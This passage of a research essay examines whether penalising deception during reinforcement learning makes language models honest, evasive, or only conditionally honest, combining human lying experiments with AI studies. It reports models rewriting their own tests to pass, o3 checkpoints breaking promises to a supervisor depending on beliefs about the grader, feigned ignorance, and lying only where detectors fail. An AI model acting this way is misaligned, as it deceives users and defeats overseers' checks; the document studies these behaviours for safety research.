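The neutral questions that Ren and colleagues use to infer a model's beliefs can also help to tell an honest hedge from an evasive one. Suppose a model acting as the seller tells a buyer that the basement "may get a little damp at times". If the model puts the chance of damp at 50% when asked neutrally, the hedge is roughly honest, but if it says 95%, it has made a known problem sound doubtful.

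Liang and colleagues used neutral multiple-choice questions in this way, and took the probability of the model's answer as its belief. Their index of indifference to truth is one minus the absolute correlation between the model's beliefs and its claims. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, apparently because the model became less committed to reporting what it believed, rather than more confused about the facts. However, the index counts only claims that something is true or false, so it can't show whether a hedge is honest. To test that, the evaluator could compare the model's belief with the listener's belief after the conversation, since honest hedging should leave the listener about as uncertain as the model.

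Repeated sampling is another way to check what the model knows. Before training some of their comparison models, Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each question and classified the question as outside the model's knowledge if none was correct. This can show that a model can answer a question it later declines, although one correct answer in 256 is weak evidence of knowledge because it may be a lucky guess. A model might learn to feign ignorance even when questioned neutrally, so the evaluator should also test a copy saved before the penalty was introduced.

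The evaluator can also check whether the model is vaguer about bad news than about good news. In the experiment by Serra-Garcia and colleagues, leaders who had the option of being vague used it 40% of the time when the value was 0.75, but only 19% when it was 1.5. They also used it 33% of the time when the value was 0, although they had little to gain by hiding it. An evaluator would therefore need to know how often a model hedges when it has no reason to mislead.

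### Testing whether a penalty teaches evasion

There is little direct evidence that a deception penalty teaches models to be vague. One of Cundy and Gleave's policies learned a cautious template that evaded its lie detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues found more deception in a trained policy when the judge also counted misleading omissions. Neither result shows how much of the caution or omission the penalty caused. The shopping assistants had no honesty penalty, and the factual questions in *TruthRL* gave the model no incentive to mislead.

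The shopping task could supply the missing evidence. Each version of the assistant would start from the same model and earn a reward for satisfying the customer. One version would have no penalty, another would lose reward for false claims, and a third would lose reward for leaving the customer with false beliefs. A fourth would lose reward for false claims but earn a bonus for correctly answering the customer's question. The experimenter would run each version several times, with both trusting and sceptical customers, and ask people what they believed after reading the conversations.

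The most informative measure would be how often the assistant claims to be uncertain when it knows the feature is missing. With 1,200 test cases, the experimenter could measure a rate near 26% to within about 2.5 percentage points for each trained model. If the penalty for false claims raised this rate or increased paltering, but left the rate of plain admissions that the feature was missing unchanged, it would have replaced lies with evasion. If plain admissions replaced the lies even with trusting customers, there would be much less reason to worry about vagueness. If evasion increased only with trusting customers, developers could reduce it by training with more sceptical ones.

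## What experiments on people show about penalties and lying

The idea that a large enough expected penalty makes honesty the better choice comes from Becker's theory of crime. Economists and psychologists have tested it in experiments where people can earn money by lying, sometimes at the risk of a fine. People lie much less than the theory predicts, and they often respond more to the size of a fine than to the chance of paying it. Some of the reasons for this behaviour don't apply to a language model in training, so it is uncertain whether a policy would behave the same way.

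### How much people lie when nobody can catch them

Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) had participants roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. The experimenters couldn't tell whether any one person had lied, but they knew how often each number should come up. If everyone were honest, 16.7% of people would report the lowest-paying number. Nobody gains by reporting that number falsely, so if 6.5% of people report it, about 39% of those who rolled it told the truth. *Lies in Disguise* estimated that 39% of participants were honest and that at most 22% lied to get the highest payment. Others lied but claimed less than they could have.

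In *Preferences for Truth-telling*, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016) combined 90 studies of this type, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. They scored a group 0 if its reports earned as much as honest reports would, and 1 if everyone claimed the maximum. The average score was 0.234. With a die that pays $1 to $6, honest people would average $3.50, and people who cared only about money would all claim $6. A group with the average score would claim about $4.09 per person, giving up roughly three quarters of what it could gain by lying.

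Higher stakes barely changed how much people lied. The most that a participant could gain ranged from a few cents to $50. Each extra dollar raised the score by 0.003 in comparisons within studies and lowered it by 0.005 in comparisons between studies. Even the within-study estimate implies that another $50 would add only 0.15. Some participants reported up to 50 times, and repetition was associated with slightly less lying.

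Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019), in *The Truth About Lies*, compared the die roll with three other methods, using 565 experiments in total.

| Task | What participants can lie about | Share who lied | Share of the possible gain they took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender–receiver game | Which option is better for another participant | 51% | 51% |
| Coin flip | Whether the coin landed on the winning side | 30% | 31% |
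| Die roll | The number they rolled | 52% at most | 30% |
| Number puzzles | How many puzzles they solved | 48% | 17% |

Roughly as many people lied about puzzles as about die rolls, but the lies about puzzles were smaller. One likely reason is that a perfect score would have looked suspicious, since in 91% of the puzzle experiments nobody solved every puzzle. Gerlach and colleagues also found signs of publication bias in most of their measures, so these averages are approximate.

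The sender–receiver game is the closest to the house sale because it has a victim. *Deception* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013) reports that in Gneezy's original 2005 version, people lied mainly when they gained a lot or caused little loss. Gerlach and colleagues found the same pattern across later studies. The share of false messages rose by about one percentage point for each extra dollar the sender gained and fell by about one point for each extra dollar the receiver lost. When they looked only at the 33 studies that randomly assigned people to higher or lower rewards, larger rewards increased lying in this game but not in the other three.

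### The fear of looking like a liar

A participant who rolls a die in private may still worry that somebody could find out the result. Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) suggested that this worry grows with the reward, which would hide the effect of larger rewards on lying. When participants only had to say whether the die matched a number they had thought of beforehand, nobody could check, and larger rewards did increase lying.

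Abeler and colleagues tested the role of reputation in two ways. In one experiment, a computer made the random draw, so the experimenters could look up the true result. Participants lied less, even though the experimenters took care to keep them anonymous and lying brought no penalty. In another, participants drew from an urn and earned more for reporting one of two results. When the chance of drawing the better result rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied rose by almost 30 percentage points. Claiming the better result looks less suspicious when that result is common.

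These results rule out a simple fixed aversion to lying, because such an aversion wouldn't depend on who can check the result or on how common that result is. Only two of the many explanations that Abeler and colleagues considered fitted all their data, and both combine a wish to be honest with a wish to appear honest.

### What happens when lying carries a fine

In *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics*, Laske reports an experiment, run with Saccardo and Gneezy, that varied the size of a fine and the chance of an audit separately. A sender sees the result of a ten-sided die and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then guesses the number. The sender starts with $10 and earns another $5 if the guess is correct or $15 if it is wrong, so a sender whose message is believed ends up with $15 after telling the truth and $25 after lying. An audited liar loses either $12.50 or the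 full $25.

Someone who cared only about average earnings would lie unless the probability of an audit was above 80% with the smaller fine or 40% with the larger one. Most participants saw one fine and one audit probability. Another 191 saw one fine but chose a message for each of the four probabilities. The table shows the share who lied.

| Chance of an audit | $12.50 fine, one chance shown | $25 fine, one chance shown | $12.50 fine, all four shown | $25 fine, all four shown |
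|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| 10% | 33.1% | 19.5% | 37.9% | 14.6% |
| 25% | 34.0% | 22.8% | 27.4% | 9.4% |
| 50% | 34.2% | 23.0% | 17.9% | 3.1% |

Laske gives inconsistent figures for the condition with a 50% chance of the smaller fine when participants saw all four conditions. Only 17.9% fits the reported average.

Without audits, 51.7% of senders lied. A 5% chance of being audited and losing $12.50 cut lying by 20 percentage points, even though it costs a liar only about 63 cents on average. Making audits ten times as likely had no further effect on people who saw only one audit probability. They seem to have reacted to the existence of audits and the size of the fine, but not to the expected fine. Those who could compare all four probabilities did respond to them, which suggests that people know the probability matters but find it hard to judge on its own.

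Only 65% of receivers followed the message, and some senders in every group may have expected disbelief and told the truth in order to mislead. That strategy could not explain why lying fell when the fine rose.

Experience also made people more sensitive to the chance of an audit. In a second experiment, with 929 participants, senders made the same choice 20 times and learned after each round whether they had been audited. In the first round, the chance of an audit again made little difference to how often they lied. Over the other 19 rounds, raising that chance from 5% to 50% lowered the rate of lying from 29.7% to 19.4% with the smaller fine, and from 16.3% to 11.9% with the larger one.

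### Frequent small fines and rare large ones

In the one-off experiment, a larger fine with a lower chance of an audit deterred lying more than a smaller fine with a higher chance. When the chance was 25% and the fine was $25, 22.8% of people lied, compared with 34.2% when the chance was 50% and the fine was $12.50. A liar was left with $18.75 on average in both cases.

*Frequency of enforcement is more important than the severity of punishment* (Teodorescu, Plonsky and colleagues, 2021) reports four studies, with 816 participants in total, in which people were repeatedly tempted to break a rule. Frequent inspections with small fines reduced violations more than rare inspections with large fines, although both cost an offender the same on average.

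Repetition may account for the difference. People tend to give a small risk too much weight when they read about it and too little when they learn about it from experience. Someone who faces a 5% chance of an audit for 20 rounds has a 36% chance of never being audited. But this can't be the whole explanation, because lying in the 5% groups didn't rise with experience, though Laske expected it to. Earlier experiments on tax evasion also gave conflicting results about whether fines or audits matter more, and several had fewer than 50 participants.

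Large fines could also deter people by making them expect more inspections. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) found that enforcers who chose severe punishments did inspect more often, but that potential offenders didn't expect them to. However, what people know about the fine can matter. *Deterrence Effects of Enforcement Schemes* (2021) found in an experiment that announcing only the minimum fine deterred lying more than describing every possible fine.

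### Fines that backfire

The best-known case of a fine that failed comes from Israeli day-care centres, where parents were collecting their children late. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) recorded late arrivals for four weeks and then introduced a fine for twelve weeks. More parents came late, and they continued to do so after the fine ended. The usual explanation is that parents had felt obliged to be punctual, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy.

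Later experiments suggest that this effect is far from general. In a stealing game that Laske reviews, small and medium fines increased theft, while large ones reduced it. Every fine in Laske's own experiments reduced lying, but even the smaller one exceeded the $10 gain from a successful lie. The one-point fine in the experiment by Khalmetski and colleagues reduced lying even though it was too small to make honesty profitable. The day-care result shows that a fine can weaken a sense of obligation, but it is poor evidence that fines for lying usually do so.

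### An aversion to lying in people and in policies

People remain reluctant to lie even after 50 repetitions and large increases in the reward. Earlier training may also make a policy lie rarely at first, but reinforcement learning that rewards lies can change the weights that produce this behaviour.

KL regularization towards a mostly honest reference model resembles a lasting aversion to lying, but the rate of lying rises much more sharply with the stakes. Suppose the reference model lies 1% of the time and the KL coefficient β is 0.1. The policy with the highest reward after subtracting the KL penalty lies in about 3% of answers if a lie gains 0.1 points, 60% if it gains 0.5 and nearly 100% if it gains 1.

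Standard GRPO could hide the effect of stakes on lying, because its normalisation can give a lie the same score whether it gains 0.1 points or 10. A policy trained this way might seem as insensitive to stakes as people are, but only because normalisation had removed the difference in reward.

The die-roll task would be an easy way to tell the two apart. The prompt would give the result of a private roll, and the reward would be proportional to the number the model reports. Unlike Fischbacher and Heusi, the experimenter would know every true result and could identify each lie. They could multiply the rewards by 1, 10 and 100, and train with and without the division by the standard deviation. If lying stayed far below the maximum in every version after thousands of updates, honesty from earlier training would be limiting the effect of the reward, much as aversion to lying does in people. If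 lying approached the maximum, the human results on stakes would not help predict how trained policies behave.

The human averages also combine different kinds of people, including many who never lie. A policy is a single set of weights, so even if people take a quarter of the possible gain on average, that doesn't imply a policy will do the same. The experimenter would need several training runs to see whether some produce honest policies while others produce policies that always lie.

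### Reputation, harm and partial lies

A model may also act as if it cared about its reputation, since it learned from human text and from training that discourages dishonesty. The reward gives it no incentive to keep doing so unless exposure lowers its score. To test this, an experimenter could tell the model in half the prompts that someone will check its answer, while scoring all answers the same way. A model that lies less when warned at the start of training, but not at the end, would have learned that the warnings don't affect its reward. The same design could test concern for victims, by changing how much a lie costs the buyer without changing what the seller earns.

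A policy could also lie partially, but for a different reason than people do. Without a detector, a policy rewarded for the number it reports does best by always claiming a six. Suppose a detector flags 40% of false sixes and 10% of false fives, and each flag carries a penalty of 5 points. A false six then earns 6 − 2 = 4 points on average and a false five earns 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, so the policy does better by claiming a five. People may avoid the highest claim to protect their image, whereas the policy would avoid it only because of the penalties. An experimenter could check this by replacing the detector with one that flags every lie equally often. If the policy went back to claiming sixes, the uneven flagging had caused the partial lying.

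### Learning from many penalties

Training resembles Laske's repeated experiment more than the one-off version, but on a much larger scale. If a run sampled 100,000 outputs, 10% of them were lies and the detector flagged only 5% of the lies, the training program would still penalise 500 lies. People's insensitivity to probability in a single decision is therefore unlikely to carry over to what a policy learns from rewards. It might carry over to a model that only reads about an audit in its prompt. One could test that by stating a 5% chance of an audit in some conversations, a 50% chance in others, and both chances in a third set, as Laske did.

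The advantage of frequent, mild penalties is more likely to carry over to reinforcement learning, although the cause there would be GRPO's normalisation, which weakens rare, large penalties. An experiment could compare three penalty schemes with the same expected penalty of 1.8 points per lie: a 90% detection rate with a penalty of 2, 30% with a penalty of 6, and 3% with a penalty of 60. Flagging known lies at random would prevent the policy from learning to evade detection. If the rare penalty failed only when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the normalisation would be the cause. If it also failed without that division, rare penalties would be a weak training signal even when the average penalty is large enough.

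A penalty for lying would be least likely to backfire as the day-care fine did if the model never read about it. Subtracting points for lies can't by itself raise their reward, but a prompt that describes the penalty might suggest that lying is acceptable as long as the model accepts the deduction. With Jiang and colleagues' coding prompts, the model rarely took shortcuts without permission, which shows that permission can matter. The online experiment *Fee vs Fine* compared a charge that people paid in advance with one they paid afterwards, in a game where they could take money from someone else. A similar test on a model would keep the rewards identical and vary only the prompt, which could call the penalty a fee, call it a punishment for breaking a rule, or leave it out. If the model lied more when the prompt mentioned a fee than when it mentioned no penalty, the wording would have made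 it less honest.

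## Whether honesty lasts when the reward grows or the penalty goes

A seller model that stopped lying because the penalty outweighed the gain may start again if the gain rises, or if the developer lowers or removes the penalty while training continues. It may also start again if it predicts that lies are no longer penalised, whether or not this is true.

The table shows these changes for a house seller with G = 1, λ = 2, d = 0.6 and f = 0.05.

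| Change | Average reward for honesty | Average reward for a lie |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Gain from lying doubles | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Penalty weight falls to 1 | −0.05 | 0.4 |
| Developer removes the penalty | 0 | 1 |
| Model believes the penalty has gone | −0.1 | −0.2 |

A small increase in the seller's gain from lying, to anything above 1.1, would make lying earn more than honesty. But new rewards can affect the policy only through further updates, so removing the penalty after training has ended leaves the weights unchanged. Without any update, the seller's next answer can still change if it forms a new belief or, once deployed, reads about a larger commission in its prompt.

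### How fast lying could return

In Hochberg's replicator model, the odds of lying grow in proportion to e^(G × time) after the penalty is removed, so making lies rarer delays their return only a little. With G = 1, a seller that lies in 1% of its answers takes 4.6 units of time to reach 50%.

Actual training also can't reinforce a lie until it samples one, so a lie that has become rare enough may not return. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this limit with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology in which a trait spreads to the extent that it correlates with success. In a small simulated policy trained with GRPO, traits that correlated with reward became more common, even though the reward didn't depend on them. A trait that none of the available outputs displayed could not become more or less common.

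Training can also make a rare behaviour rarer without penalising it. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) used a game in which a familiar key usually works but a hammer is sometimes the better choice. When the models tried the hammer often enough, training moved them towards the better choice and closed 74–95% of the gap in reward between the starting model and the best possible policy. When they rarely tried it, training kept rewarding the key and cut the already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. A seller that almost never lies might likewise become even more honest after the penalty ends, as long as its honest answers sometimes earn reward, but a few successful lies could reverse the trend.

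KL regularization can preserve honesty too, but only if the reference model is honest. The best policy depends on the current reward, the reference model and β, not on earlier penalties. With G = 1, β = 0.5 and a reference model that lies in 1% of answers, the best policy lies in 7% of answers once the penalty is removed. If the developer instead uses the penalised policy as the new reference model, and it lies in only 0.01% of answers, the best policy lies in 0.07%. With β = 0.1, the best policy would lie in 69% of answers even with this more honest reference model.

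### Cutting the payoff for honesty

Bottman and Oblomkov tested what happens to honesty when bluffs start to earn reward partway through training. In their logic puzzles, honesty should survive if an honest attempt earns more reward on average than a bluff (pr > b). They first trained a model for 200 steps on the harder puzzles, rewarding only valid proofs and refutations. Then they began rewarding bluffs too, at a level where an honest attempt by the original model would have earned only 92% as much as a bluff.

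The model stayed at least 67% honest in all three runs and ended at 78–82%. When the original model was trained on the second reward from the start, its honesty fell to 4–15% within 40 steps and had only partly recovered by step 160.

The first phase helped in two ways. It raised the success rate of honest attempts from 0.66 to 0.77, so after the switch an honest attempt earned about 7% more reward than a bluff. It also gave the pull of true claims, which causes the early dip in honesty, time to fade before bluffs were rewarded.

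*Honesty Is a Race* reports a single run on the easier puzzles. For the first 100 steps, honest attempts earned about three times as much reward as bluffs. Bottman and Oblomkov then cut the reward so that the original model's attempts would have earned 95% as much as a bluff. The trained model succeeded more often, so its attempts earned about 106% as much as a bluff. Bluffs reappeared after the cut, but honest attempts then outcompeted them, and the model stayed 89–99% honest for another 100 steps.

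In all these runs, honesty still earned the higher reward after the change, which wouldn't be true if a developer removed a penalty that was the only reason it did. One comparison run comes closer to that case. Its first phase used the lottery, which rewards honest verdicts at random, so the model's success rate did not improve. After the cut, an honest attempt earned only 93% as much as a bluff. Honesty fell to 29%, even though it had been well rewarded for a hundred steps, and then recovered to 83%, probably because practice raised the success rate.

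The recovery also depended on a task where practice increases the reward for honesty. An agent that sells houses can get better at finding quiet ones for buyers who want them, but if it is rewarded only for selling one noisy house, practice won't make it more rewarding to tell the truth about the noise.

### Cheating that disappears and comes back

A behaviour can become rare in training and then return without any change in the reward. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on programming problems. The models could rewrite the function that tested their programs, though no prompt suggested it. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing every test.

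For about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs failed the new ones. They then tried to solve the problems properly but rarely succeeded. After about step 25, they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with print statements that always passed, and cheating became their main behaviour. The pattern appeared in all five runs of each model.

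Wu and Tang argue that cheating returned because honest work earned too little reward. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never went back to cheating, but Llama, which solved fewer, did. They also limited how many correct programs could contribute to each update. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 made cheating return sooner in both models. These results show that a 15-step lull in cheating is poor evidence that it has stopped for good. The runs had no penalty, so they don't show what happens when one is removed.

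In other runs, Wu and Tang did penalise cheating. One penalty came from a language-model judge. Another was based on the model's activations, and reduced the reward for outputs that scored above their group's average for "shortcut" thinking. They then gave every model new problems where it could rewrite the tests, with no penalty and no further training.

| Training | Cheating afterwards, Phi-4-mini | Cheating afterwards, Llama-3.2-3B |
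|---|---|---|
| Could cheat, no penalty | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Could cheat, judge penalty | 31.6% | 23.6% |
| Could cheat, activation penalty | 24.9% | 15.1% |
| Couldn't cheat, no penalty | 2.5% | 1.9% |

The activation penalty in the table is the better of two versions. Both penalties left much more cheating than training in which cheating was impossible. If training continued without a penalty, cheating in the replicator model with a gain of 1 would take 1.1 units of time to grow from 24.9% to half of all outputs, but 3.7 units to grow from 2.5%. A developer who can close a loophole therefore has a reason to do so before training, instead of penalising its use and hoping the effect lasts.

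### What the model believes its grader rewards

A model may be honest only because it expects dishonesty to reduce its reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A reward-seeking model can still behave well. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) gives the example of a model that sees how to cheat on its tests but refrains because a grader would probably catch it. Until it stops expecting to be caught, it behaves like a model that never considered cheating.

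To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues, mostly at the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, used *synthetic document fine-tuning* to change what models believed about their graders. In this method, a language model writes thousands of memos, news articles and academic papers that treat a claim as true, and the model under study learns to predict their text, as it did in its original training. For each claim about coding style, they used roughly 4,600 documents. The documents described what graders and other authorities wanted but never how AI models behaved, because a model could simply have imitated that behaviour.

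They could have put the claim in the prompt instead, but a capable model might have disbelieved it or realised it was being tested. In one of their examples, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward this.

Telling a model only what its grader rewards would also have been ambiguous, because the model might conclude that its developers wanted the same thing. So Højmark and colleagues trained one copy on documents in which OpenAI's grader rewarded completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and another copy on documents with the roles reversed.

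They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool. It could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so, for an early and a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
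|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference in promise-breaking between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points in the early checkpoint to 78 in the late one. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after reading that the grader rewards completion as it had before reading any documents. Only the belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because both discussed honesty at length.

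The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports. The model's beliefs about the grader made little difference at the early checkpoint but a large one at the late checkpoint.

Another experiment makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better. Højmark and colleagues taught four checkpoints conflicting preferences about neutral coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

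These checkpoints had no safety training, so the results don't show how the released o3 would behave. They come from a single training run, and the documents changed the model's beliefs about the grader and the leadership at the same time. The experiment compared a grader that rewards honesty with one that rewards completion, so it didn't test what happens when the model believes nobody is checking. Most importantly, it didn't start with a policy that an honesty penalty had made honest.

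The result may not hold for other models either. In a course project titled *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Højmark and colleagues found a much larger effect in models trained to cheat on coding tests. On one set of short programming tasks, gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after that training. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew only from 2 to 15 points. A seller that has learned to lie for reward before the penalty begins may therefore be more likely to treat the penalty as another grader preference to satisfy.

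### Compliance or habit

Researchers who expect penalties to produce compliance point out that training scores behaviour, not the reasons behind it. If a detector is always running, a seller that is honest by habit earns the same reward as one that is honest only when a detector is running. In terms of the Price equation, the reason for being honest is then uncorrelated with reward, so training favours neither seller. Mallen and Shlegeris's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) similarly argues that training selects a *cognitive pattern* to the extent that it leads to behaviour that gets it selected, but that how likely the pattern was to begin with also affects the outcome.

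Gaps in detection give conditional honesty an advantage. Suppose the detector doesn't work on 10% of conversations, perhaps because they are in a language it doesn't cover, and the seller can tell which ones. If there are no false alarms and a lie gains 1 point, a seller that lies only in those conversations earns 0.1 points more on average than one that is always honest. In the replicator model, conditional honesty would take about 46 units of time to grow from 1% of the population to half. Open lying would disappear long before that, so a developer could stop training while the policy was still honest everywhere, or continue until it was honest only where the detector worked.

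Varied training may strengthen the same tendency. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reasoning about reward is more likely to take over when the training tasks are more diverse. Finding out what the grader checks helps with nearly every task, whereas a rule like "don't call noisy streets quiet" helps with only one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help test arguments of this kind, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

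According to Højmark and colleagues, Schoen and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that their honesty training carried over significantly less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. Højmark and colleagues call this preliminary support for the idea that such training can teach a model what is rewarded in particular settings without changing what it prefers.

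Honesty may last as a habit because being honest everywhere is simpler to learn than lying only when it is safe. A model that lies selectively has to recognise when it is safe, and this skill gains it nothing if the detector has no predictable gaps. Chat models have also usually had earlier training in honesty, which makes the habit easier to form. Penalties can affect people's behaviour after they end, though not always as intended. In the day-care study, parents kept arriving late after the fine was removed.

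The effects of honesty training can also extend beyond the situations it covers. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to replicate a result from OpenAI, which had used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness. After 100 training steps, GPT-OSS-20B improved on these traits in areas the training hadn't covered, did better on other alignment tests, and became harder to corrupt with prompts that gave it a bad persona. Two other models showed much weaker effects, which Samyani and Jozdien attribute mainly to the quality of their data and to newer models having less room to improve.

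This is evidence that rewarded honesty can spread to new situations, but little evidence about whether it lasts when incentives change. The training rewarded good traits directly, with no competing reward for deception like the one the house seller faces. A persona prompt is also a weaker challenge to honesty than thousands of updates that reward lies.

### Removing the penalty

None of these experiments penalised a model for deceiving until it became honest, then removed the penalty and continued training. The house task would suit this test. The experimenter would first reward sellers only for viewings until they lied often, then add a penalty until they lied in less than 1% of conversations, counting lies by checking their claims against the known facts. Training would then continue on copies of each seller, some with the penalty, some without it, and some with the penalty and double the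 reward for a viewing.

The most useful comparison would be with sellers that lie equally rarely but have never been rewarded or penalised for lying. With 10,000 conversations per seller, the experimenter could match lying rates near 1% to within about 0.2 percentage points. All the sellers would then train without a penalty. If lying returned faster in the penalised sellers than it appeared in the others, the penalty would have suppressed a skill the model still had. If it returned more slowly, the penalty would have made the model somewhat more resistant to lying.

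A seller could also stay honest because it never happened to try a lie. To rule this out, the experimenter could insert a few prewritten lies into some sellers' training groups, so that GRPO has lies to reinforce. Some runs should also omit KL regularization, which could hold the policy near an honest reference model and be mistaken for habit.

Lowering the penalty in small steps would show whether earlier training affects the policy's honesty. If lying stopped at λ = 1.82 while the penalty was rising, and only the current rewards matter, it should return at about the same weight. The experimenter would have to let the policy settle at each weight, since Jiang and colleagues' runs at λ = 1 were still changing after 120 steps. The experimenter would also have to track how often honest sellers succeed, because a seller that had become better at honest selling would stay honest at a lower penalty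 even without a habit of honesty.

To test the effect of beliefs, the experimenter would keep the rewards and the penalised sellers' training unchanged, and fine-tune copies of these sellers on different sets of documents. One set would describe the developer as having stopped penalising lies, and another would describe the penalty as continuing. A third set, on an unrelated subject, would show how much fine-tuning itself changes the sellers' honesty.

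If the sellers lied more as soon as they believed the penalty had ended, they would have been honest only to avoid it, and a developer couldn't rely on their honesty after deployment. If the belief made no difference but lying returned under further training, the honesty would be a habit that new rewards can overwrite. A developer could then deploy the sellers without the penalty but would have to restore the penalty for any later training that rewards viewings. If lying stayed rare even after the inserted lies had earned reward for thousands of steps, the habit would be much stronger than current evidence gives reason to expect.
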